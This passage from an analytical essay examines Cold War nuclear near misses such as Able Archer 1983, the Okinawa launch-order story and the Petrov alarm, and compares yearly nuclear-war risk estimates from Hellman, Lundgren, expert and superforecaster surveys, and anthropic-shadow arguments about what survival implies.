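The Politburo's silence is strong evidence against the most dramatic claim, that Soviet leaders nearly ordered a strike. They would probably have met if they had thought an attack was coming. Yuri Andropov, the Soviet leader, was too ill to attend meetings, but his security staff recalled no emergency visits to his bedside. The end of the alert is weaker evidence. Rainer Rupp, an East German spy at NATO headquarters, later said that his handlers contacted him on November 9 to ask whether NATO was preparing to attack, and that he saw no sign of it. If he remembered correctly, the alert may have ended because the fear of an attack had passed.

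### What later releases added

Perroots's memo became public in 2021, in an *Editorial Note* in the State Department's official history. American intelligence had discovered the Soviet military alert from intercepted messages, and Gordievsky knew nothing about it. This counts against Miles, who had earlier argued that the story of a war scare depends almost entirely on Gordievsky. Soviet fighter-bomber divisions in East Germany had orders on November 2 to arm one squadron in each regiment and keep it ready to fly within 30 minutes. If the order applied to every regiment, it covered at least 108 aircraft. A second American report, a month later, stated that the alert of the Soviet 4th Air Army in Poland "included preparations for immediate use of nuclear weapons".

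Miles (2021) replied in *The Mythical War Scare of 1983* that the information about the aircraft did not prove they carried live nuclear weapons. He also cited the reasoning in the 1984 US estimate that Moscow would have alerted far more than a few air units if it had expected war. These are fair points, but he did not discuss the report about the 4th Air Army, the most alarming item in the memo.

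Sources disagree about when the exercise began, and the date affects how the Soviet alert is interpreted. The British report dated the exercise to November 2–11, and Perroots remembered a start on November 3. A letter reproduced in Unredacted's *War Scare* (2017) rejects the dates of November 2–11, citing a US Air Force report from the time, and Miles puts the exercise on November 7–11. If it began on November 2, the alert started with it and looks like a reaction. If it began on November 7, the alert came five days before it and may have had more to do with the Soviet national holiday on the 7th. Officers in Soviet missile bunkers heard that the holiday made an attack more likely.

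In November 2025 the National Security Archive released a February 1984 article from a confidential Soviet General Staff journal. In it, a colonel complained that NATO's 1983 exercises were so realistic that they were hard to tell from preparations for a real attack. Because he was writing for fellow officers, the complaint is less likely to be propaganda, but it covers the whole year's exercises. The CIA study released with the article does not settle how much of the war scare was real fear.

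### What if Perroots had recommended an alert?

Miles and Perroots were mostly answering different questions. Miles asks whether Soviet leaders actually came close to ordering a strike, while Perroots asked what would have happened if the Americans had reacted differently.

On the morning of November 5 Perroots read the first intercept report and told his commander, General Billy Minter. Minter asked whether to raise the real alert level of American forces, and Perroots advised him to wait. He later wrote that he was unsure what he would have advised if he had known everything that came out afterwards. He also learned from Gordievsky that KGB analysts expected a Western attack to come from a NATO alert level called State Orange, which the exercise was then simulating. A real American alert would have matched what the analysts had been told to look for.

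The illustrative table below starts from that morning. One column assumes that Soviet commanders were calm, and the other that they were afraid.

| Step | Commanders calm | Commanders afraid |
|---|---|---|
| Minter puts American forces on real alert | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Soviet commanders take this for preparation to attack | 0.01 | 0.3 |
| Their response leads to nuclear war | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| All three | 1 in 6,700 | 1 in 220 |

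Someone who is 80% confident that the commanders were calm should weight the two results by 0.8 and 0.2, which gives about 1 in 1,000. Nearly nine-tenths of that figure comes from the column this person thinks is probably wrong, so they can consistently think both that Miles is probably right and that Perroots's advice mattered. Evidence that raised their confidence to 95% would lower the estimate to about 1 in 2,700.

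### Organisations that hide or misread their failures

In these disputes, historians rely on records kept by organisations that had reasons to look competent. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan compared two theories using accidents and false alarms in the American nuclear forces. One holds that an organisation can run dangerous technology safely if it adds backups and learns from its mistakes. The other, developed by the sociologist Charles Perrow, holds that complex, fast-moving systems will sometimes fail in ways nobody foresaw, and that backups can create new ways to fail. Sagan found more support for Perrow's theory, partly because people inside the organisations hid mistakes to avoid blame or treated a narrow escape as proof that the safeguards worked.

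The false warning of June 1980 recurred three days later because NORAD had left the faulty equipment in use while it tried to reproduce the error. Petrov said that his superiors reprimanded him for failing to fill in his logbook. Officers who expect such treatment have a reason to conceal false alarms.

Sagan's work also shows how hard it is to establish who knew what. During the Cuban crisis, Air Marshal Kenneth Cross raised the readiness of Britain's nuclear bombers. Lewis and colleagues report Sagan's view that senior civilians, including the prime minister, did not fully know about it. Other accounts say that Cross was in constant touch with the defence ministry and stayed within his authority. Crews recall sitting in their cockpits for some hours on October 27, ready to take off within five minutes, and nobody has explained why they did so when the official alert level was lower.

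Secrecy can make the danger look larger or smaller. East German intelligence shredded many of its files in 1989, but according to the historian Vojtech Mastny it kept those that showed its agents as competent professionals and peacemakers. This is a reason to be cautious about both Rupp's story and the calm tone of the East German files. The State Department has reissued its official history without the 15 pages that contained Perroots's memo.

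### Two surveys, two conclusions

Lewis and colleagues examined 13 cases between 1962 and 2002 and concluded that the risk of inadvertent nuclear use was higher than most people had thought. In *"On the brink"—really?*, Tertrais (2017) reviewed 37 alleged nuclear crises and 12 technical incidents and concluded that none had come very close to nuclear use and some had been very far from it.

Historians chose their cases differently. The Chatham House team looked for episodes in which someone considered using nuclear weapons and nearly did so through misjudgement or misperception. They left out weapons accidents, such as Goldsboro, and the Berlin crisis of 1961, because they thought both sides in Berlin had escalated deliberately. A list that includes only cases of near use will make nuclear history look dangerous. Tertrais started from every episode that others had called a close call, including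 many weak ones, so his typical case was bound to look milder.

The two surveys also interpret human judgement differently. In November 1962, a British intelligence officer in Moscow, Gervase Cowell, received the telephone signal that the spy Oleg Penkovsky was supposed to use to warn of an imminent Soviet attack. Cowell guessed that the Soviets had arrested Penkovsky and learned the code, and did not report the signal to London. Lewis and colleagues see a case like this as evidence that safety depended on one person ignoring instructions, while Tertrais thinks the people in charge of nuclear weapons have nearly always been careful and counts their care as part of the system.

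Which view is right depends on what other officers in Cowell's job would have done. If 99 in 100 would have acted as he did, his judgement was a reliable barrier, but if only half would have, it was luck that he was on duty. Neither survey measured this, although exercises in which officers don't know the warning is false could help.

The two conclusions are also more compatible than they seem. If each of Tertrais's 49 episodes had a 1% chance of ending in nuclear use, it would be fair to call each one "not so close", but the chance of at least one ending that way would have been about 39%.

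### Weighing a story that may be false

In 2015 John Bordne, a former airman, said that nuclear cruise missile crews on the American-held island of Okinawa had received what looked like a valid launch order on October 28, 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis. By his account, Captain William Bassett grew suspicious, partly because the forces were not at the highest alert level and partly because most of the targets were outside the Soviet Union, and he stalled until a superior cancelled the order. Bassett had died by the time the story appeared, and other veterans of the missile unit told the newspaper *Stars and Stripes* that the incident did not happen.

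*What we could learn from the frequency of near-misses*, an online essay, treats the story of Bassett and Bordne as true and proposes an annual day in their honour, while a sceptic might strike it from the list. An analyst can use more of the available information by multiplying the danger the incident would have posed by the probability that it took place.

Suppose the analyst initially gives the story a 50% chance of being true. If it were true, there might be a 20% chance that the other veterans a reporter found would all deny it, because they were off duty, had forgotten or were keeping a secret. If it were false, the chance might be 90%. By Bayes' rule, their denials would lower the probability that the story is true to 0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.9), or about 18%. If a true incident of this kind had a 10% chance of ending in a launch, the story would add about 1.8 percentage points to the estimate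 of danger, compared with 10 if it were counted as fact and none if it were ignored.

A starting probability of 50% may be too high, since dramatic Cold War stories have a poor record of accuracy. Torigian's (2021) review of Miles's work, *Article Review 1024*, notes that Khrushchev probably never banged his shoe on a table at the United Nations. If we start at 10% instead, the same denials reduce the probability to about 2.4%, and the story adds only 0.24%.

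A story can also be partly true. The crews may have received a garbled message that confused them for a few minutes without anyone coming close to a launch. If the analyst gives two-thirds of the 18% to that milder version and a third to Bordne's, the contribution falls from 1.8% to about 0.6%. The details that make a story frightening are often the ones a witness is most likely to have exaggerated over fifty years, so they need a separate probability.

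## What yearly risk of nuclear war do analysts and forecasters infer?

A government deciding how fast to disarm, or how much to spend on preventing accidents, needs to know how likely nuclear war is in a given year. Analysts have tried to estimate this as engineers do for reactors, by multiplying the frequency of dangerous events by the chance that each one escalates. Forecasters usually state a probability directly.

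Their figures cover periods from two months to a century, so they need a common scale. If the yearly chance r stays the same for n years, the chance P of at least one war is

P = 1 − (1 − r)^n, which gives r = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/n)

A 5% chance over 21 years is 0.24% a year. Dividing 5 by 21 gives nearly the same answer, but division understates the yearly risk when the total probability is large. A 61% chance over 44 years is 2.1% a year, but division gives 1.4%.

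### Hellman's crises

In 2008 the Stanford engineer Martin Hellman modelled one route to war, a crisis like that of 1962 that grows into a full-scale war between the United States and Russia. Baum and colleagues set out his equation:

wars per year = initiating events per year × chance that one becomes a major crisis × chance that the crisis leads to nuclear use × chance that nuclear use leads to full-scale war

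Hellman counted three initiating events in about 50 years, or 0.06 a year. They were the Cuban crisis, President Reagan's threat of a new blockade of Cuba, and NATO's plan for missile defences in Eastern Europe. One of the three became a major crisis, which gives 0.33. History offers no data for the last two steps, so he let each range from 0.1 to 0.5. The product runs from 0.06 × 0.33 × 0.1 × 0.1, about 0.02% a year, to 0.06 × 0.33 × 0.5 × 0.5, about 0.5% a year. (In his later chapter Hellman remembers the bottom of the third range as 0.01, which would make the lowest result ten times smaller.)

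Multiplied together, the first two numbers give only the rate at which major crises happened, one in 50 years, so they are not separate evidence. Hellman has since merged them and now counts one major crisis in the 66 years from 1955.

His newer estimate is simpler and higher, at about 1% a year, meaning between 0.3% and 3%. He reaches it by ruling out 10% and 0.1%. He rejects 10% because the world would have needed extraordinary luck to get this far. He rejects 0.1% because it implies that current policies could continue for about 1,000 years before a war became likely. At the past rate, those years would bring the 15 Cuba-like crises that he doubts the world could get through without a nuclear war. In *Comments on NRC Study Mandated by Section 1674 of the FY2020 NDAA* (2020), written for a National Research Council study, he adds that he has informally polled about 1,000 people and that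 the vast majority found 10% too high and 0.1% too low. The poll is weak evidence for his limits, since it shows only that they sound reasonable to his audiences.

The lower limit is the more doubtful one. If a crisis like Cuba comes once in 66 years and has a 3% chance of ending in nuclear war, it adds only 0.045% a year to the risk, or 0.015% using Bundy's 1 in 100. Such crises would each need a 66% chance of ending in war to produce 1% a year by themselves. Hellman doesn't claim that. He thinks the worst month of 1962 probably held more than a tenth of all the risk since 1955, so lesser crises and accidents could account for much of the rest. His 1% therefore depends heavily on how dangerous those smaller events were.

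### Lundgren's three pathways

In *What Are the Odds?*, Lundgren (2013) tried to add up the risk from smaller events. He estimated a 61% chance of nuclear war during the 44 years of the Cold War, or 2.1% a year. This combined a 13% chance of war arising from a crisis, a 44% chance of war arising from a mishap and a 19% chance of a conventional world war that turned nuclear. The chance of escaping all three was 0.87 × 0.56 × 0.81, or 39%.

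For the crisis route, Lundgren began with the Cuban crisis and averaged Kennedy's odds with Bundy's to get a 21.3% chance of nuclear war. He assumed that war required a trigger, such as an American invasion of Cuba, and that a trigger would lead to nuclear war half the time, which implied a 42.7% chance of a trigger. He gave this estimate little weight, treating it as equivalent to having seen half a trigger in 1.17 crises (0.5 ÷ 1.17). Because the Cuban crisis passed without a trigger, he lowered the chance of a trigger to 0.5 ÷ 2.17, or 23%, and the chance of nuclear war to 11.5%. Giving the initial estimate ten times the weight would have left the chance of war at about 20%. Lundgren judged that all the other Cold War crises together were as dangerous as a second Cuban crisis. Since they also passed safely, he put the chance of nuclear war for the whole set at about 14%.

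For mishaps, he started with a list of 20, mostly American, compiled by Alan Phillips, a radiologist who campaigned against nuclear weapons. He doubled the number to allow for Soviet secrecy and added Able Archer and the Petrov alarm. He counted a mishap during a crisis as one unit of risk, a mishap in calm times as half a unit, and a false warning that left leaders only minutes to decide as five units, for a total of 100. He judged that the system mistook something harmless for an attack in only one mishap, Petrov's. One mistake in 100 units, combined with his starting assumption, gave a 1.4% chance of a mistake per unit.

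Counting only mishaps that actually happened, Lundgren puts the chance of accidental nuclear war during the Cold War at 34.9% with the Petrov incident and 14.6% without it. But Petrov told his superiors that the alarm was false, so it is debatable whether anyone in the chain of command made the mistake that Lundgren counts. Lundgren also puts the chance of war at 30% to 40% if Petrov had reported an attack, whereas an estimate that works through each step to war, allowing for the ground radars and for cautious leaders, can easily give 1 in 500.

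Able Archer, which historians argue about far more, hardly affects Lundgren's estimate. If the Soviet Union never took the exercise for a possible attack, it drops only from 34.9% to 33.2%. Lundgren's method counts each mishap both as a danger and as a danger that passed safely, and for Able Archer the two effects almost cancel out.

The third method uses older history. The political scientist Jack Levy listed nine wars between 1495 and 1945 that involved at least two-thirds of the great powers. Lundgren took 2.5% a year as the rate of such wars in a world without nuclear weapons, used the 66 years after 1945 to estimate how much nuclear threats might have lowered it, and assumed that 65% of such wars would turn nuclear.

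When he halved or doubled every input in the optimistic direction, the 61% estimate fell to 16%, and when he did the same in the pessimistic direction, it rose to 95%. These correspond to yearly risks of 0.4% and about 6.5%.

### False alarms, and a model without a total

Anthony Barrett, Seth Baum and Kelly Hostetler (2013) studied one route to nuclear war in more detail, in which the United States or Russia mistakes a false alarm for an attack. They followed the American chain of command. An alarm automatically brings officers together to look at the warning. The officers may call a second conference to assess the threat, and those in the second may call a third to brief the president. The study calculates the yearly rate of war by multiplying the number of alarms per year by the chances that an alarm reaches the second conference, then the third, and then ends in a launch.

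The Senate investigators' count gives about 98 alarms a year. If 1 in 50 reached the second conference, 1 in 200 of those reached the third, and 1 in 10 of those ended in a launch, the chance of a launch would be about 0.1% a year. Those three odds are invented. Records can help estimate the odds of the early steps. The alarm of November 1979, for example, got as far as the second conference, which ended after six minutes. The odds of the final steps have to come from judgement. Barrett and his colleagues estimated this chain of probabilities separately for calm periods and crises. They also separated ordinary faults from terrorist nuclear explosions, which officers would find harder to dismiss.

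According to Lundgren, their conclusions did not differ significantly from those of 1980s studies that used the same American alarm data. One of those studies estimated about a 50% chance of accidental nuclear war during a 30-day crisis.

In 2018 Baum, Robert de Neufville and Barrett extended the approach to all 14 routes they could think of. In six, a state that knows it is not under nuclear attack strikes first, after a direct war, a proxy war or a crisis escalates, intentionally or not. In the other eight, a state launches because it wrongly believes it is retaliating. Four start with a real explosion that was not an act of war, such as an accident or a terrorist bomb, and four start with a false alarm caused by an exercise, a harmless event, a human error or a technical fault. The total yearly rate is the sum of the rates for all 14.

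They declined to calculate that sum because they thought it would take considerable guesswork and probably be quite wrong. The calculation needs a frequency and a chance of escalation for each scenario. Their 60 historical incidents give some idea of frequency, but they searched more thoroughly for wars and American incidents than for nuclear terrorism, and they found no incidents for two scenarios. The chance of escalation depends on how close each incident came to nuclear war, which they had declined to score.

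They also rejected the simplest estimate, which counts 1945 as one nuclear war in 72 years and gives a risk of 1.4% a year. World War II began before any country had nuclear weapons and ended when only one did, so nobody could retaliate. The estimate is close to Hellman's 1% by coincidence.

### Experts and superforecasters

Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024), in *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, asked 110 specialists in nuclear policy and 41 superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions in forecasting tournaments) how likely it was that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period by 2045. The median estimate was 5% among the experts, 1% among the superforecasters and 10% among 401 members of the public. The middle half of the experts' estimates ranged from 1% to 18.5%, a wider spread than the gap between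 the expert and superforecaster medians.

The same people also estimated the chance that a nuclear weapon would explode before 2030 other than in a test.

| Kind of explosion | Experts | Superforecasters | Experts' figure ÷ superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate: a state attacks with accurate information | 1.0% | 0.5% | 2 |
| Inadvertent: a state wrongly thinks it is under attack | 1.3% | 0.1% | 13 |
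| Accidental: safeguards fail and nobody ordered it | 1.0% | 0.05% | 20 |

The two groups nearly agree about deliberate attacks but disagree about false alarms and accidents, where most of the evidence consists of near misses. Experts may know the close calls better and give them more weight, though the survey did not test this. General attitudes don't seem to explain the gap, since the two groups gave similar answers about how reliable deterrence is.

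There is no strong reason to prefer either the superforecasters' or the experts' forecasts. The superforecasters' record comes mainly from questions that resolved within six months, so it is weak evidence of their skill over two decades. They spent longer on the surveys, though, at about 13 hours compared with the experts' 7.5.

Older surveys that Williams and colleagues cite gave higher figures. In 2005 Senator Richard Lugar asked 79 specialists how likely a nuclear attack was within ten years, and their median answer was 20%, or 2.2% a year. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk?* reports lower figures from a 2022 tournament in which 169 forecasters assessed existential and catastrophic risks. The median probability that nuclear weapons would kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2100 was 8% among experts and 4% among superforecasters.

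### Forecasts during the war in Ukraine, and since

In October 2022, Russian forces were losing ground in Ukraine. Samotsvety, a forecasting team with a strong competition record, estimated a 16% chance that Russia would detonate a nuclear weapon there within 12 months, and a 1.6% chance of a nuclear war spreading beyond Ukraine. In November, Good Judgment, a company that employs superforecasters, estimated a 5% chance of a detonation in Ukraine. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) includes these forecasts because a war could delay AI.

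Matthew Bunn, a nuclear policy specialist at Harvard, notes in *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War* (2026) that US agencies saw a 50% chance of Russian nuclear use if Ukraine's counteroffensive threatened Crimea. If Russia would have used nuclear weapons only in that case, Samotsvety's 16% estimate would imply about a one in three chance that the counteroffensive would threaten Crimea.

Forecasts made during a crisis don't convert well to a yearly risk. That October, traders on the prediction market Hypermind put the chance of a hostile detonation within two months at 11%. If that risk persisted for a year, the yearly chance would be about 50%, but the traders were estimating the risk over two dangerous months.

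Many newer public forecasts measure something other than the risk of war. Good Judgment Open's *Before 1 January 2027, will a nuclear device be detonated somewhere* (2025) counts any nuclear explosion, including a test or an accident. Manifold's *Will any Nuclear weapons be used by the US till 2027?*, a small play-money market, showed 9%, but an American test would be enough for a "yes". Bunn's slides from September 2026 use a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000 only to illustrate how small risks add up. The Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) describes a more useful design, a pilot study of how far experts and skilled forecasters agree on the chances of nuclear use and of escalation afterwards.

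### One yearly scale

| Estimate | Event it counts | Chance per year |
|---|---|---|
| Samotsvety, October 2022 | Russian nuclear detonation in Ukraine | 16% |
| Good Judgment, November 2022 | Russian nuclear detonation in Ukraine | 5% |
| Lugar's experts, 2005 | Nuclear attack anywhere | 2.2% |
| Lundgren, 2013 | Nuclear war, average over the Cold War | 2.1% |
| Samotsvety, October 2022 | Nuclear war spreading beyond Ukraine | 1.6% |
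| Hellman, about 2021 | Major nuclear war | 1% (0.3% to 3%) |
| Hellman, 2008 | Full-scale US-Russian war growing out of a crisis | 0.02% to 0.5% |
| Public, 2024 | More than 10 million deaths | 0.5% |
| Experts, 2024 | More than 10 million deaths | 0.24% |
| Superforecasters, 2024 | More than 10 million deaths | 0.05% |
| Experts, 2022 tournament | At least a tenth of humanity killed | 0.11% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 tournament | At least a tenth of humanity killed | 0.05% |

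The estimated risk can depend heavily on which event is being forecast. Samotsvety's estimate for nuclear use in Ukraine was ten times the estimate it made the same day for a wider war.

Between the Cold War models and today's forecasts, views about near misses matter more. Lundgren's 61% allows for crises that might have happened but didn't. If we count only the crises and mishaps that did happen, his figure is 44.3%, or 1.3% a year, about 27 times the superforecasters' 0.048%. That gap can be split into three parts:

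- **Views of past near misses.** Lundgren's figure depends on seven judgements about crises and mishaps. Halving or doubling each of them in the optimistic direction lowers it to 7.3% for the whole Cold War, or 0.17% a year. That is a factor of 7.6.
- **Different events.** The superforecasters' figures for deliberate and inadvertent explosions before 2030 add up to 0.6%, or about 0.105% a year. Their figure for 10 million deaths is 0.048% a year. That is a factor of 2.2.
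- **Everything else, including changes since the Cold War.** What remains is 27 ÷ (7.6 × 2.2), a factor of 1.6.

Changing each of a few judgements about the past by a factor of two is enough to explain most of the gap, while the different definitions of the event explain much less. The calculation doesn't prove that superforecasters reason this way. The factor for the different definitions may be too large, because Lundgren seems to have had a big war in mind, which is closer to the superforecasters' event than a single explosion is.

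### What historians object to, and what analysts answer

One objection is that conditions change, so a rate averaged over 1962 and 1995 describes neither year. Lundgren himself puts the chance of nuclear war at 14% for the Cuban crisis as it happened, but at 37% if the same crisis had happened after the mid-1970s, when both sides felt more pressure to launch on warning.

Hellman accepts that the danger has varied enormously, but argues that nobody knows when the next dangerous month will come, so a constant average is the only reasonable model of the future. His argument is fair for someone planning over a century, but a constant average doesn't help a president who wants to know whether this month is dangerous.

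Forecasters can partly avoid the problem by making conditional estimates. The median expert in the 2024 survey put the chance of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan by 2030 at 25% and thought an invasion would multiply the risk of catastrophe by 2.3. Together with the median estimate of a 5% risk by 2045, this implies a risk of about 11.5% if China invades and 2.8% if it does not.

The long peace since 1945 is also weaker evidence of a safer world than it seems. *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019) simulated wars from 1823 to 2003 as if the underlying rate had never changed. Most of the simulated histories contained a stretch at least as long and as peaceful as the decades after 1940. The model gives a 43% chance per century of a war with as many battle deaths as the Second World War. But large wars are so rare that a real decline would be hard to detect, and the model does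 not account for nuclear weapons.

Another objection is that there are too few cases. One major crisis in 66 years is consistent, at the 95% confidence level, with a true rate between one in 12 years and one in 2,600 years. Analysts answer that near misses are more numerous, but these improve the estimate only to the extent that analysts agree on how dangerous each one was. Lundgren's 95% range for the chance of nuclear war from mishaps alone during the Cold War is 3.5% to 78%.

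Some historians, such as Radchenko, doubt that anyone can put numbers on such events, and figures like 34.9% do give a false impression of precision. But his judgment of B-59, "exceedingly small", is also an estimate, and a reader cannot tell whether it means 1 in 100 or 1 in a million.

Williams and colleagues give an example of how vague words about probability can mislead. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of 1961, the Joint Chiefs put the chance of success at 30% but described it to Kennedy as "a fair chance", which he reportedly took to mean that the odds were good. In a 2018 survey, readers took "a real possibility" to mean anything from 20% to 80%.

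Hellman defends very rough estimates as good enough for many decisions. He says a yearly risk of 1 in 100 million, about the same as that of an asteroid impact large enough to cause extinction, would be acceptable, while a risk of 1 in 100 would give a child born today worse than even odds of avoiding nuclear war over an 85-year life. The superforecasters' estimate is between the two, at about 4% over the same lifetime.

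## Does surviving show that the danger was small?

The world has gone about 80 years without a nuclear war, and many people take that as evidence that the danger was never great. Bayes' rule can measure how strong that evidence is.

Suppose a pessimist gives the Cuban missile crisis a one in three chance of ending in nuclear war, and gives five other events, such as the Petrov alarm and Able Archer, a 5% chance each. An optimist gives Cuba 1% and the other five 0.1% each. These numbers are illustrative, though the pessimist's figure for Cuba matches the lower end of Kennedy's estimate and the optimist's matches Bundy's.

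| | Pessimist | Optimist |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of getting through Cuba without war | 0.667 | 0.99 |
| Chance of getting through the other five | 0.95^5 = 0.774 | 0.999^5 = 0.995 |
| Chance of getting through all six | 52% | 98.5% |

Peace had a 98.5% chance if the optimist is right and a 52% chance if the pessimist is right, so the peaceful outcome favours the optimist by less than two to one. Someone who started out undecided should now be about 66% confident in the optimist's numbers and 34% in the pessimist's. Their estimate of the danger in another crisis like Cuba falls from 17% to 12%, which is still frightening.

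Survival becomes stronger evidence for the optimist as the pessimist's list grows. With 50 smaller events at 5% each instead of five, the pessimist's chance of peace would be about 5%, and peace would favour the optimist by about 18 to 1. *Nuclear war anthropics*, an online discussion, describes a 2021 podcast whose host, Julia Galef, had probabilities for the Cold War's close calls that each seemed reasonable but together seemed too high. The natural remedy is to lower the individual probabilities.

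At Hellman's estimate of 1% a year, the chance of 80 years without nuclear war is about 45%. At 0.1% it is 92%, and at 10% it is about 1 in 4,600. Eighty years without nuclear war therefore all but rule out a 10% yearly risk, but barely help to distinguish 1% from 0.1%.

A record with no catastrophes sets an upper limit on the risk but doesn't give an estimate of it. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, accuses some physicists of neglecting this distinction when they argued that a new particle collider would not destroy the Earth. One group used astronomical evidence to put the risk below 2 in 100 million over ten years, and added that the collider would be safe to run for 500 million years. But if the risk were right at that limit, running the collider for that long would probably destroy the Earth. For nuclear war, the 80-year record sets an upper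 limit on the annual risk of about 3.7%, at the 95% confidence level.

### Disasters that leave nobody to record them

Some writers think survival is even weaker evidence that the danger was small, because only survivors are left to examine the record. In *Anthropic Shadow* (2010), Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom argue that this distortion, called an observer selection effect, makes people underestimate the risk of disasters that could wipe them out.

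One argument starts from the fact that people can study the past only where their ancestors survived. Their history will contain no extinction of their own line, however common such extinctions are. It will also contain few disasters of the kind that usually cause extinction, because most places that suffered one have no surviving observers. Forecasts based on the past frequency of such disasters will therefore be too low.

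The numerical case, which first appeared in Ćirković's *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007), concerns a volcanic eruption like that of Toba in Sumatra 74,000 years ago. On one speculative hypothesis, Toba reduced humanity to about 1,000 people. Suppose such an eruption has a 50% chance of happening in a given period, and that humans have a 10% chance of surviving it. Now imagine 1,000 planets like Earth. Eruptions strike 500 of them, and people survive on 50 of those. Of the 550 planets that still have people, only 50, or 9%, have an eruption in their past. The true chance is 5.5 times higher. In general, if P is the chance of the disaster and Q is the chance of surviving it,

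share of surviving planets with the disaster in their past = PQ ÷ (1 − P + PQ)

This share falls to zero as Q does, however large P is. Ćirković and his co-authors conclude that nobody should trust a historical estimate for an event that would certainly kill everyone. They recommend evidence that doesn't depend on Earth having survived, such as telescope searches for asteroids. Turchin (2022), in *A Pin and a Balloon*, thinks the bias would usually shorten the time Earth is expected to stay habitable by a factor of 10 to 100, which still leaves millions of years.

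### The case for updating in the ordinary way

The arithmetic of the 1,000 planets is correct, but critics dispute the inference that survivors should raise their estimates.

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, points out that the argument omits the fact that anyone survived at all, which is itself evidence. Suppose the chance of an eruption in each period is 1 in 2 under one theory and 1 in 11 under another. People have lived through 11 periods and find traces of exactly one eruption. As before, humanity has a 10% chance of surviving each eruption.

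| What the people know | Probability if the chance is 1 in 2 | Probability if the chance is 1 in 11 | Which theory it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans survived all 11 periods | 0.14% | 39% | 1 in 11, by about 280 to 1 |
| Given survival, there was one eruption | 39% | 10% | 1 in 2, by about 4 to 1 |
| Both together | 0.054% | 3.9% | 1 in 11, by about 72 to 1 |

The middle row shows the effect that Ćirković and his co-authors describe. Among survivors, a record of one eruption in 11 periods is more typical of a very dangerous planet. But so few people survive on such a planet that the top row far outweighs the middle row. Someone who tossed a coin of unknown bias 11 times and saw one head would also favour 1 in 11 over 1 in 2 by 72 to 1. The survivors can therefore use the frequency in their record just as the coin tosser does.

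Thomas anticipates the objection that survivors are not like coin tossers, because they could not have seen any other result. He imagines Jill, a Martian whose planet is safe. Jill could have watched life on Earth die out, so she can clearly treat its survival as evidence. Jack, on Earth, knows everything about the eruptions that Jill knows. They differ only in who they are, which has no bearing on volcanoes, so if Jill should conclude that eruptions are rare, Jack should too.

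Stuart Armstrong's *Anthropics made easy?* argues that surviving the Cold War is evidence that it was less dangerous. Five of the seven people Armstrong asked, at or around a conference, disagreed. Survival can seem to carry no information, because anyone discussing the question must have survived. A commenter on the essay responds with the example of a game show in which six contestants face a challenge that half of them pass, and six face one that a third pass. Three of the five who get through faced the easier challenge, so a contestant who gets through should think it more likely that they faced the easier one, even if nobody interviews the losers.

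### The premise in dispute

Thomas's argument depends on the philosopher David Lewis's view that someone who knows the chance of an event should usually have the same credence in it. Thomas applies this view even to events that change how many people will exist, an approach he developed in *Doomsday and objective chance* (2021).

The alternative is to apply the rule to an imagined person who does not yet know who they are. Suppose this person thinks it equally likely that the world contains 10 people or 100. Learning "I am Jacob" then favours the smaller world by ten to one, because Jacob is one of 10 people there and one of 100 in the larger world. On this view, credences about any event that affects the population, such as a deadly eruption, can differ from the known chances. Thomas finds it odd that ordinary reasoning about coins should depend on how many people might eventually exist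 because of a toss. He admits that opponents are likely to resist this point.

Treating yourself as a random draw from humanity does not by itself bring the distortion back. *Please Do Anthropics with Actual Math* compares a Cold War that humanity had a 1% chance of surviving with one where the chance was 90%. Someone who starts at even odds between the two, and reasons as a random draw from everyone who ever lives, is still only 1.1% confident in the dangerous version after surviving.

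Survival stops being evidence that the danger was small only under stronger assumptions. There would have to be so many planets like Earth that some were bound to survive even if the danger was large, and we would have to treat ourselves as drawn at random only from people living after the danger had passed. Everyone in that group has survived, so survival favours neither a large danger nor a small one. No observation can settle whether to reason this way, and *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (2026) is a recent attempt to derive the correct rule. But these assumptions go well beyond the fact that the dead keep no records. Thomas's argument is stronger unless someone can give an independent reason to accept them.

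The issue matters most for natural disasters that could kill everyone. Using the ordinary method, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, treat our species' 200,000 years of survival as evidence about natural risks. If the risk had been 7 in 100,000 a year, the chance of lasting that long would have been about 1 in 1.2 million. They worried that without a long safe past, there might be nobody to do the calculation. Thomas replies that if observers need a long safe past, their existence is itself evidence that the risk was low. In *The Precipice*, Ord judged that selection effects had probably not distorted the historical record much, though he noted that there were few papers on the subject.

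### Most nuclear wars would leave survivors

A nuclear war would probably not have killed everyone, so the distortion would be limited even if Thomas were wrong. *Anthropic Arguments and MAD* (2013) explains that a random draw would favour peaceful histories only by the ratio of today's population to the population after a war. *We've been fine before so we'll be fine again is a fallacy* estimates, without giving a source, that an all-out war would kill about 70% of people. That would leave 2.4 billion of today's 8 billion, a ratio of 3.3. The ratio would be smaller if the population had had decades to recover.

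The table returns to the undecided person at the start, who was choosing between the optimist and the pessimist.

| How that person treats 80 years of peace | Resulting confidence in the optimist |
|---|---|
| As ordinary evidence | 66% |
| As a random draw from people alive afterwards, if war leaves 30% alive | 56% |
| As a random draw from people alive afterwards, if war leaves nobody | 50% |

The whole philosophical dispute moves the answer by 16 percentage points, because peace was weak evidence to begin with.

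It doesn't make extreme pessimism plausible either. If the chance of nuclear war since 1945 had been 99%, and each history with a war had 2.4 billion survivors, only about 3% of the people alive today across all the possible histories would be living in a peaceful one. A commenter on *Nuclear war anthropics* objects that survivors would have fewer universities and more urgent worries, and guesses that a tenth as many people would be thinking about such questions as in a peaceful history. Even if we count only people thinking about such questions, just 9% would be in a peaceful history.

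### Why near misses are less distorted than disasters

Near misses are a better record for this purpose because, by definition, people lived through them. If each near miss had a 1% chance of killing everyone, the formula with Q at 0.99 implies that survivors' counts would be at most 1% too low. If each had a one-in-three chance, they would be at most a third too low. Secrecy is a much larger problem. Turchin guesses that only about one nuclear near miss in ten is public, which would make the public count about a tenth of the true number.

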